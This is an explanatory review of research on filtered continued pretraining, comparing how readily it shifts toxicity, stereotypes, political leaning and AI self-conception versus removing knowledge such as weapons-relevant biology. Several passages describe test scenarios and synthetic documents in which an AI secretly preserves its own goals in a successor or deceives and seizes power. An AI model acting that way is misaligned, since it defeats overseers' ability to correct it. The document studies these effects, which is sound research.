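# Whether continued pretraining on filtered text changes a model's dispositions more readily than it removes its knowledge

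## What is filtered continued pretraining, and what would count as changing a disposition or removing a fact?

In filtered continued pretraining, a researcher takes a released language model and trains it further on ordinary text from which documents of some unwanted kind, such as abusive forum posts or virology papers, have been removed. This is a much cheaper substitute for training a new model on filtered text from the start, which few research groups can afford.

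A common reading of the experiments so far is that continued pretraining on filtered text quickly changes a model's manner but leaves most specific facts and technical knowledge in place. The model produces fewer insults, leans less on a stereotype or picks up another style. If so, we can learn something useful from a cheap continuation experiment about filters aimed at a model's values, but rather little about filters aimed at its capabilities. But the contrast could also be an artefact, because people who study toxicity and people who study dangerous knowledge train for different lengths, on different text, and score the results with different tests.

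### The stages of training

A language model starts as a large set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. In pretraining, a program feeds it the opening of a document and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model can learn a lot from this training. Continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires the algorithm for long multiplication. Continuing a forum quarrel requires some model of the people quarrelling, including their goals and tempers. The model therefore learns facts, skills and temperaments through the same procedure, with no labels to distinguish them.

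Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any text in any voice. Chat training, or post-training, then uses dialogues between a user and an assistant to push the assistant's replies towards what the developer wants. According to Marks and colleagues, this stage mostly selects and refines one character from the many that the base model can already produce.

Many developers now put another stage between the two, called midtraining or annealing, which is a shorter run on a smaller, higher-quality mix of text. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text moves the parameters, normally falls as training goes on. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), training restarts on selected data and the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining, and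 then 50 or 100 billion more of long documents. They also released the data and the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters), so an outsider can resume training from almost any point with different text.

Continued pretraining is more next-token training on ordinary documents, applied to a model that has already been pretrained. The amount of text varies widely. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2025) lists projects that adapted models to medicine, law, mathematics or code with about 15 billion to 620 billion tokens. The best-known experiment on toxicity, in *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), continued pretraining GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, on about 150,000 web documents, perhaps a hundredth as much text as the smallest of those projects used. Many projects also use replay, which mixes some general pretraining text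 back in to limit forgetting. Replay is sensible for most purposes, but it needs care here because unfiltered replay puts back the text that the filter removed.

### Filtering from the start and filtering later

Most filters combine a word list with a classifier. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models without knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. Their word list passed any document with fewer than two suspect terms, which cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents using almost no compute. In the two-stage version, they ran a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, on the remaining documents and removed those that scored above a threshold. The classifier was meant to keep harmless biology documents that the word list had flagged. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

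That is capability-related filtering, which removes text because of the knowledge or skill it teaches. Value-related filtering removes text because of the attitudes or conduct it displays. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used word lists to remove general discussion of AI systems, along with hostile portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. Their lists flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.

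Either kind of filter can go in at the beginning of a model's life or after it.

| | Filtering from the start | Filtered continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | Random | Those of an already pretrained model |
| The unwanted text | Never in the training data, apart from what the filter missed | In the original training data, absent from the later data |
| Example | O'Brien and colleagues: new models on 550 billion tokens | Gehman and colleagues: GPT-2, continued on non-toxic web text |
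| Why the model might lack the trait | It never formed | Later training weakened or displaced it |

An intervention can also begin partway through pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares runs of 600 billion tokens in which the intervention starts immediately, after 20% of the tokens, or later.

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to delete particular material from a trained model, uses the same two procedures under other names. *ReLearn* (2025) defines the ideal result as a model that behaves identically to one trained without the deleted data, but uses approximations because retraining takes too much compute. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a baseline that continues training the model on only the data it is allowed to keep, on the assumption that the rest will fade. This amounts to filtered continuation,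 except that the material meant to fade comes from an earlier fine-tuning run.

Filtered continued pretraining is designed to withhold content, not to contradict it. A corpus that never mentions Mount Everest withholds the fact that Everest is the tallest mountain, while one that repeatedly calls K2 the tallest contradicts it. The two are easy to confuse in practice because a filtered corpus is still full of other text, some of which may contradict what was removed.

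### Dispositions, facts and procedures

A disposition is what a model tends to do by default. Recent work on evaluation calls much the same idea "propensity", and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally contrasts what a system tends to do with what it can do. In one of Tice and colleagues' test questions, for example, the model has to imagine designing its own successor and choose between a method that gives the successor the developers' goals and a method that secretly preserves the model's own. A model that usually picks the secretive method has a disposition, whatever else it knows about machine learning.

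Factual knowledge is the recall of a specific association without help from the prompt, such as that Everest is the tallest mountain and stands 29,029 feet high. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to carry out a multi-step task, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), the source of both examples, estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model and 30% of the time in a larger one. For mathematical questions, it almost never did, and the same documents tended to help with many problems of one type. A fact therefore seems to depend on a few identifiable documents and a procedure on a broad range of them, so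 a topic-based filter will probably exclude the fact more cleanly than the procedure.

More of a disposition, unlike more ability, can also make success less likely. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard model of test-taking, in which the chance of success on an item is σ(a(θ − b)) and never falls as ability rises. Here θ is the ability, b the difficulty, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), and rescales the product, so that success is likely only when θ lies between b₁ and b₂. Its example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which an agent can get wrong by being either too reckless or too timid. Removing a fact therefore has an obvious end point,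 the score of someone who is guessing, while changing a disposition has an end point only once someone specifies a target level.

Dispositions and facts can overlap, as in the stereotype that nurses are women and engineers are men. Part of this stereotype is a learned statistic. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared the gender associations of 62 occupations in a simple model of word meaning with British employment figures and found a correlation of 0.57, and the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports similar correlations for the pronouns that language models predict. But in the experiments of *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), the models' choices followed people's beliefs about who does which job more closely than they followed the American labour statistics. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) sorted 37 tests of bias and found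 that more than half left open whether the right answer was the one that describes the world or the one that treats people properly. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) poses the same scenario both ways and measures how the model's answers change. Without such a check, a lower bias score after continued training might mean that the model's default became fairer or that it forgot a statistic.

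Toxicity also combines a disposition with a skill, since insulting someone effectively takes ability. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on clean web text plus a rising share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The models' output grew more toxic, and the models also got better at recognising toxic text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text from the start lowered both the tendency to produce it and the ability to identify it. A fairer comparison than insults against virology might therefore be to filter a single body of toxic text and measure both how often the model produces such text and how well it recognises it.

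### Four kinds of measurement

The most direct way to measure a disposition is to count how often it shows up in text the model generates. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 short continuations for each prompt, scored them with an automatic toxicity detector, and reported how often at least one of the 25 crossed the detector's threshold. For GPT-2 and harmless prompts, the figure was 48%. If every prompt carried the same risk, that would correspond to about 2.6% of individual continuations. Halving that rate would lower the 48% figure to about 28%, rather than 24%. The detector also makes errors, such as overrating the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority.

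Forced choice takes less work to score because no judge has to read free text, and it works on base models. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action, and recorded how often a model picked the misaligned one across eight prompt formats, with the options in both orders. However, this method records only a stated choice. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that "what would you do" questions have little connection to situations with consequences, and that scores mix up tendency with competence whenever the items differ in difficulty. They address the second problem by making the items so easy that competence hardly matters.

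Researchers usually test knowledge with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on biology with some bearing on weapons, and found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. They therefore kept a subset of 868 questions that other models had failed to guess from the options alone. They also made a fill-in-the-blank version of 1,076 questions, which scores the probability of each answer separately so that the model cannot compare the options. Without these changes, a model could lose the biology during continued pretraining but still do well on the test because it is good at multiple-choice questions, and so appear to have forgotten nothing.

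The last measurement is relearning speed, which is how fast an ability returns when the model is briefly trained on the missing material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost the same outputs on both languages. When each was trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the imitator recovered the language far faster than the oracle learned it, so the two models still differed internally despite their similar outputs. Relearning is a form of elicitation, which means trying to draw out what a model can do, whether through examples in the prompt or brief further training. It is a much stricter test than counting insults under ordinary prompts. A comparison that tests knowledge by relearning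 and dispositions by ordinary prompts is therefore biased towards finding that dispositions change more readily than knowledge is removed.

### The claim in testable form

Let S₀ be the starting model's score on some test, S_F the score of a model filtered from the start, and S_C the score after filtered continuation. The share of the gap that continuation closes is

g = (S₀ − S_C) / (S₀ − S_F).

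The claim is that g, the share of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models that continued pretraining closes, is larger for the disposition than for the knowledge when the starting model, number of tokens and learning rate are the same. On one part of Tice and colleagues' test, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. A continued model that scored 38% would have closed half the gap, so g would be 0.5. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unfiltered model scores 50% on a biology test, a filtered one 30% and a continued one 46%. Then g for knowledge is 0.2, and the claim holds for this pair. The claim would be false if, over a range of such pairs, g were about equal for the disposition and the knowledge, or larger for the knowledge.

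Several things can distort the comparison. Any further training shifts a model somewhat, so S₀ should be the score of a copy of the model trained further for just as long on unfiltered text. The gap in the denominator also has to be much larger than the noise, because with a gap of 14 points, a two-point error in S_C moves g by 0.14. Finally, g can exceed 1. When Tice and colleagues left the data unfiltered and added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, the misaligned share fell to 9%, which gives a g of about 2.6. A "clean" corpus that happens to contain many examples of good behavior would therefore inflate g for the disposition for reasons unrelated to what the filter removed.

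Much of the material for a proper test already exists. Tice and colleagues built their unfiltered model on a checkpoint from O'Brien and colleagues, so there are comparable models filtered from the start of pretraining, one to remove talk about AI and one to remove hazardous biology. They are the same size and were pretrained on largely the same text. Their midtraining mixes differ, so an experimenter would have to redo that stage before comparing the two.

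## Does further training on clean text make a model less toxic or change its style?

Researchers first used continued pretraining on filtered text to reduce toxicity, and much of the evidence that the way a model writes is easy to change still comes from these experiments. Most later papers follow a 2020 design that used a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters.

### The GPT-2 experiment

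Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API to score an open replica of GPT-2's training text, about 8 million web documents. Perspective API is a commercial classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They trained GPT-2 for three passes on the 2% of documents with the lowest scores, about 152,000, and trained a second copy on the most toxic 2%.

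Gehman and colleagues kept only the cleanest 2% of the collection, which had an average toxicity score of 0.02. This is a stronger intervention than filtering out toxic documents, which would have removed only the roughly 2% that scored 0.5 or more. Some of the effect may therefore come from the kind of prose in the cleanest documents and not from the absence of abuse.

The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations crossed the 0.5 threshold.

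| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Trained further on the cleanest 2% | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Trained further on the most toxic 2% | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| Trained further on random documents with toxicity labels | 26% | 44% | 84% |

Training on clean text lowered the figure in every setting, and training on toxic text raised it. The last row is the closest to a control. For that model, Gehman and colleagues put a toxicity label in front of each randomly chosen document, then put the non-toxic label in front of each test prompt. The figures fell only a little even with the label, so further training by itself probably explains little of the effect.

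General ability also seemed to decline only slightly. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token as an equivalent number of equally likely options. On held-out web text, it rose from 18.0 to 18.6 after training on clean documents and to 18.5 after training on toxic ones.

### From 25 samples to one

A drop from 88% to 59% sounds modest, but these figures describe the worst of 25 attempts. If every prompt had the same chance p of producing toxic text in a single sample, the chance of at least one toxic sample in 25 would be

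1 − (1 − p)²⁵.

Setting this to 0.88 gives a p of about 8.1%, and setting it to 0.59 gives 3.5%, so the rate per sample fell by more than half. The same calculation gives a fall from 2.6% to 1.0% for non-toxic prompts, and from 1.6% to 0.4% with no prompt.

With no prompt, all samples have the same starting point, so the assumption is sound. Real prompts differ a great deal, and the conversion understates the average toxicity rate whenever the rate varies between prompts. If half the prompts have a rate of 0.2% and the other half a rate of 10%, the average rate is 5.1%. The chance of at least one toxic sample, averaged over the prompts, is about 49%, which the formula would convert to only 2.6%.

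The metric also hides progress on the worst prompts. If a prompt's rate of toxic continuations falls from 40% to 20%, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples stays above 99%. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts for which every model they tested, including the one trained on clean text, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Some of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others were innocuous but contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

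Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, reported the share of toxic continuations directly. They used 1,225 prompts that had led all the off-the-shelf models in the earlier study to produce toxic text. Training GPT-2 on the cleanest 2% of documents lowered this share from 38.9% to 16.5%, a factor of 2.4. The rough conversion implies a factor of 2.3 for toxic prompts, so it seems to give about the right proportion.

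Training on the cleanest 5% lowered the share further, to 11.2%. This set was slightly more toxic on average but about 2.5 times as large, which suggests that the amount of clean text mattered more than its purity. The reduction also varied by type of toxicity, with profanity falling from 30.0% to 7.9% but flirtation only from 27.6% to 15.8%.

Park and Rudzicz got their lowest figure, 5.75%, by also changing how the model generates text. They trained another copy of GPT-2 on toxic documents and, at each step, scaled down the score of any word that this copy gave a higher probability than the clean copy did. If the gap was 0.02, for instance, they multiplied the word's score by e⁻², or about 0.14. Because this reduced toxicity further, the clean copy had evidently kept some of its tendency to produce toxic text.

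### Larger models and the cost in ability

Results from GPT-2 don't reliably predict how large models respond. *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) repeated the clean-text experiment on five models pretrained on the same corpus. The table gives their results before and after three passes over the clean documents. Toxicity is again the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, here measured over all prompts. Accuracy is the average over nine language tasks.

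| Parameters | Toxicity | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% → 37% | 17.8 → 18.0 | 46.7% → 46.0% |
| 357 million | 58% → 43% | 13.2 → 13.3 | 50.0% → 49.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 59% → 43% | 10.2 → 10.4 | 54.3% → 54.7% |
| 8.3 billion | 59% → 45% | 7.9 → 8.1 | 60.0% → 59.1% |
| 530 billion | 59% → 49% | 6.3 → 7.3 | 64.6% → 63.4% |

All five models started about equally toxic, but toxicity fell half as many percentage points in the largest as in the smallest, and the largest model's perplexity rose more. By a rough estimate, the rate of toxicity per sample fell by about 45% in the smallest model and 24% in the largest. A continued-pretraining experiment on a small model may therefore exaggerate how easily a large one changes.

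More training did reduce toxicity, but it also lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues also tried training on the least toxic half of text that the models had generated themselves. The 530-billion-parameter model had 43% toxicity and 62.6% accuracy after three passes over this text, and 39% and 58.8% after five. Doubling the amount of generated text gave a better trade-off, with 41% toxicity and 62.0% accuracy.

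The accuracy figures are only weak evidence that knowledge survived. Tasks such as HellaSwag, BoolQ and WinoGrande mostly test reading and common sense, so a model could lose many specific facts and still keep its score.

Training on text that people have judged harmless does not always make a model less toxic either. When Wang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on online comments that human annotators had labelled non-toxic, its toxicity rose slightly, from 59% to 61%. They suspect the comments were still too toxic on average.

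More recent work uses synthetic text that researchers have designed to reduce toxicity. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, trained a copy of GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2) on hate speech and then generated text x with a high value of

s(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x),

which means text that the original model finds much more likely than the hate-speech copy does. If τ is the change in parameters that the hate speech caused, then to a first approximation, training on such text pushes the parameters in the direction of −τ. That goes well beyond withholding toxic text.

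It also worked on models other than GPT-2. For LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 58% to 29% on prompts about the same social groups as the hate speech. On prompts about disability, which Lu and colleagues had left out of the hate speech, it fell from 49% to 26%. These figures come from different prompts and a different classifier, Detoxify, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

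But LLaMA-2's score on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, also fell from 41.7% to 36.3%. Since guessing scores 25%, the model lost about a third of its margin over chance. At a lower learning rate, toxicity fell only from 58% to 55%, but the MMLU score still dropped to 37.3%. Training on text sampled from ordinary GPT-2 XL gave similar results, with toxicity at 57% and MMLU at 37.8%. In these last two runs, the MMLU score changed more than toxicity did, contrary to the usual claim that dispositions change more readily than knowledge. The most likely reason is that training on a weaker model's output damaged the model generally, since nothing in the method targets exam knowledge. The lower score could also mean that the model got worse at handling the questions rather than that it forgot the answers.

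Training on ordinary GPT-2 XL samples made other models less toxic. Toxicity fell from 60% to 46% in Falcon, a 7-billion-parameter model. A control run on unfiltered text is meant to detect drops like this.

The newest method, from *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to rewrite hate speech as clean text with a similar meaning, then trains other models on the result. Because each rewritten document says politely what the original said rudely, the data trains models against the toxic style rather than only leaving out examples of it. Toxicity fell from 54% to 18% in GPT-2 XL and from 59% to 16% in LLaMA-2, whose exam score fell from 40.9% to 38.6%.

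The quality of the output suffered more. For LLaMA-2, the perplexity of the generated text rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and the variety of word pairs across the 25 continuations fell by about half. This loss of variety also affects the toxicity score. Suppose two models each produce toxic text in 3% of samples. If the first has a 3% risk on every prompt, its chance of at least one toxic sample in 25 is 53%. If the second always gives the same continuation to a given prompt, and that continuation is toxic for 3% of prompts, its chance is still 3%. Real models are nowhere near this extreme, but a model that repeats itself can look less toxic than it is.

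### What the classifier counts as toxic

Gehman and colleagues, Park and Rudzicz, and Wang and colleagues all used Perspective API both to choose the clean text and to score the results. Their models may therefore have learned partly to avoid whatever Perspective API scores as toxic, whether or not it is abusive. Jigsaw, which runs Perspective API, updates it regularly, so scores from different years may not match.

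The overall effect is still real. Wang and colleagues asked 187 crowdworkers to rate text from 19 models, and each model's average human rating correlated at 0.97 with its average classifier score. Agreement on individual texts is weaker. When Gehman and colleagues rated 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves, their ratings correlated at 0.65 with the classifier's scores.

The classifier is least reliable for models that produce little toxic text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) cut the figure for toxic prompts from 87% to 41% with their strictest filter, applied from the start of training. They found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with high toxicity scores. This is likely because false alarms make up a larger share of flags when toxic text is rarer. Suppose a classifier catches all toxic text but also flags 1% of harmless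 text. If 8% of a model's samples are toxic, about one flag in ten is a false alarm, but if only 1% are toxic, about half are. Some of the study's false alarms came from the test cutting text off after 20 tokens, which can turn the beginning of a harmless word into a swearword.

Toxicity classifiers also tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or is written in African-American English, a variety of English with its own grammar. In the prompts that Gehman and colleagues collected, toxicity scores had a weak positive correlation (0.16) with the likelihood that the text was in this dialect.

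This bias distorts the experiment twice. The filter removes harmless text by and about minorities from the training data, and the model then gets a better toxicity score for no longer producing such text. Suppose 8 of every 100 samples are scored as toxic, but 2 of these are harmless mentions of gay people. If the model stopped producing these harmless mentions, its toxicity score would fall by a quarter without the model becoming any less abusive.

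Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) looked for this damage directly in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They write that further training on non-toxic data "aims to erase an LM's knowledge of toxicity via catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities while learning new material. They applied this and other detoxification methods to a medium-sized GPT-2, then measured perplexity on tweets in African-American English and on equivalents in what they call White-Aligned English.

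Detoxification substantially raised perplexity on toxic tweets. It also raised perplexity on harmless tweets, disproportionately on those that were in African-American English or mentioned a minority. For a method that steers the model during generation, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets with minority mentions. In a separate test, crowdworkers compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2. With every method, including further training, the detoxified models were more likely to drift off topic when the prompt was in African-American English.

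Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the labels. Annotators who do not know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse targets minorities, so words for those groups often appear in toxic text. Further training on the text left after filtering then makes the model less toxic but also worse at handling the dialect.

These results make it harder to maintain that training on clean text changes a model's behavior but not its knowledge, because predicting a dialect well is a kind of knowledge. They also do not show that the model forgot what toxic language is. A model that has only become less inclined to use insults will also assign them a lower probability, and so have a higher perplexity on toxic tweets.

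Wang and colleagues found less harm when they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own filtered output. Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences about people of European, Asian, African and Hispanic background rose by about 9% to 10% for each group. But encyclopedia prose about a group is a much easier test than tweets in that group's dialect.

### Period style and modern knowledge

Training on old books can test changes in style and knowledge with the same text. A collection from around 1800 is written entirely in period prose and never mentions cars. If continued pretraining changes style more readily than it removes knowledge, a modern model trained further on these books should pick up the prose but still know about cars. The closest experiments used lighter methods than full continued pretraining, but their results mostly fit this pattern.

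In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) divided books from 1750 to 1940 into five periods, with 10 million tokens for each. They adapted Llama 3, a modern model with 8 billion parameters, to each period by training a small set of added parameters. They also trained much smaller models from scratch on the same books. The Llama models for the earlier periods became clearly better at predicting text from their own period than from others, while those for the later periods specialised less.

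To test for modern knowledge, Fittschen and colleagues took example sentences from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which dates the first known use of each sense of a word, and removed a word near the end. A model passed if the missing word was among its 100 most likely answers. They defined leakage as the pass rate on senses that arose after the model's period, and divided it by the pass rate on earlier senses to adjust for stronger models guessing better.

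Even after this correction, the adapted Llama models leaked more than the models trained from scratch. In one example, the missing word was "pound", used in a sense related to cars. The Llama model for 1750 to 1820 ranked it first, while the model trained from scratch on the same books gave it a very low probability.

The comparison leans towards finding that knowledge survives, because allowing 100 guesses picks up even faint traces of modern knowledge, whereas the style measure is an average over ordinary text. The training was also light, so heavier training might remove more. But "pound" was the model's first guess, which the generous pass mark does not easily explain.

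Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial chat model, on about 2,000 pairs of passages and continuations from books of 1905 to 1914. They used a separate model to guess the publication date of the fine-tuned model's output. The spread of guessed dates was almost the same as for real books, with a divergence of 0.002, where 0 means identical. GPT-4o, a larger model given only instructions and one example, scored 0.310, and giving it twenty examples did not help.

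People were harder to fool. For this test, Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on questions and answers drawn from 250 period passages about topics that people now understand differently, such as the cause of beriberi. Experts saw four answers and had to pick the one from a real period source. They chose the real answer 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and an answer from one of two unmodified models 14% of the time. The test doesn't show whether modern facts, modern attitudes or small slips of style gave the fine-tuned model away.

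Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliable simulation of the past may require pretraining on period text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Language Model from 1913*, training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 54 billion tokens of historical text. They built a test of 2,344 historical events to check whether the model's knowledge stops in 1913.

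## Do bias, political leaning and a model's picture of itself as an AI also move?

Stereotypes, political opinions and expectations about how an AI system would act are closer to what people usually mean by values than toxicity and period prose, which are matters of how a model writes. Training late in a model's development can shift all three, by amounts ranging from barely visible to almost the whole scale. But nearly all the large shifts come from experiments in which researchers added or rewrote documents, so they are weaker evidence about filtering than their size suggests.

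### Swapped pronouns and partisan text

One of the cleanest early experiments used Pythia, a family of models whose developers released the training data in its exact order and checkpoints from throughout training. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues reran the end of training from a late checkpoint, using the same text with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They reran the last 7% of training, about 21 billion tokens, for four models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also reran the last 21%.

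They measured the result with WinoBias, which checks which pronoun a model links to an occupation, and CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model finds a stereotyped sentence more likely than a less stereotyped version. The swap reduced the preference for the stereotype. On WinoBias, the effect was larger in the larger models, enough to turn a preference for the stereotyped pronoun into a preference against it. The largest model changed least in the detoxification experiments of Wang, Ping and colleagues, but the WinoBias result shows that resistance to late training doesn't always grow with size.

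The original Pythia models were trained on the same documents with the pronouns unchanged, which makes them an almost perfect control. However, swapping the pronouns differs from filtering because it adds text that contradicts the stereotype. For example, a sentence about an engineer and his drawings becomes one about an engineer and her drawings. A filter would have deleted the sentence without giving the model a counterexample to its existing association between engineers and men.

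Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) came closer to ordinary continued pretraining in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on news articles and Reddit posts from the left, centre and right. They scored each model's agreement with the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10. Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved a model in that direction. In the most striking case, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.04 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most of the other shifts were small, and Feng and colleagues concluded that the leaning from the original pretraining is hard to alter.

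Later work has made small shifts on this questionnaire harder to interpret. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that chat models changed their answers when a statement was paraphrased, and also when they could reply freely instead of picking an option. A change of a point or two after continued pretraining could therefore reflect the wording of the statements as much as the model's politics. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, pushed GPT-3.5 clearly to either side with a modest amount of partisan text, but he did so by fine-tuning a commercial chat model, not by continued pretraining.

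### Stories about AI systems

When a prompt tells a base model that it is an AI assistant, the model predicts what such an assistant would do, based mainly on what people have written about AI systems. Much of that writing describes systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice and colleagues asked whether training on such descriptions makes models choose the same way, a possibility they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

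The study compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on 50 billion. One was trained on unfiltered data, and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The study kept the filtered corpus the same size by repeating documents that had passed the filter.

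The synthetic documents were modelled on scenarios from the test. Of the test's 4,174 scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 from a textbook. For each article or podcast scenario, language models wrote roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar choice and took the aligned action, and about as many in which it took the misaligned one. The documents, which included news reports, lecture transcripts and film plots, explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the textbook scenarios, so results on those scenarios show whether the effect spreads beyond the situations in the training data.

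They also tried adding the documents late. In one variant, the synthetic text appeared only in midtraining. In another, they took a finished base model and continued pretraining for 1 billion more tokens, half of them synthetic and half replayed from midtraining. They raised the learning rate back to its midtraining peak for this run, which lasted only about 240 updates. All the models then went through the same chat training, first on about 4 billion tokens of dialogue and then on about 260,000 pairs of better and worse replies.

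The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action. The last column gives this rate for the article questions after chat training, with no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message).

| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Filtered from the start | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
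| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Aligned documents in continuation only | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned documents in continuation only | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |

Filtering from the start made a difference of 18 points on the textbook questions and 14 points on the article questions for the base model. Adding aligned documents had a much larger effect. Adding misaligned documents throughout training raised the rate modestly on the article questions and hardly at all on the textbook questions.

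The continuation runs show the largest effect. The aligned and misaligned runs had the same starting model, learning rate and amount of text, but they ended at 0.9% and 73.5% respectively. The gap must therefore come from what the documents describe, which partly makes up for the lack of a run on replayed text alone. Continuation used 500 million synthetic tokens, about a tenth as many as the models given such documents throughout training had seen.

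Chat training narrowed the gaps between the models and changed their order. Aligned documents helped most when they were included throughout training (13.2%), but adding them in a short continuation came close (15.2%). Adding them in midtraining was clearly worse than either, although it used the same synthetic documents as the continuation. The model trained with misaligned documents throughout even did better than the unfiltered one (26.9% against 34.9%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away later, as in the 4chan experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues. Tice's team did only one run of each kind, so chance might explain some of these reversals.

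Part of the filter's effect also survived chat training, but how much depends on the prompt. With no system prompt, the filtered model beat the unfiltered one by only 4 points. With the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the gap was 10 points (41.0% against 31.4%). The 10-point gap is more comparable to the base-model result, because the model was also told that it was an AI in that test.

### Data order or data content?

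When the first draft appeared, a reader objected on a forum that the lasting effect might come from the content of the documents rather than their placement in pretraining. If so, an ordinary model trained on the same documents at the end would keep the effect just as well, and the reader gave even odds that it would. The continuation run is close to the experiment the reader proposed, and the small gap between 15.2% and 13.2% after chat training favours content over placement. The poor midtraining result fits neither explanation.

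The same reader suspected that much of the effect came from how closely the documents resembled the test questions. The effect was nearly as large on the textbook questions, which partly answers this concern. But those questions share the article questions' format and themes, and the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both sets. Tice and colleagues also tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, and stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. These matched the test questions less closely and had far less effect than the documents built around the test scenarios.

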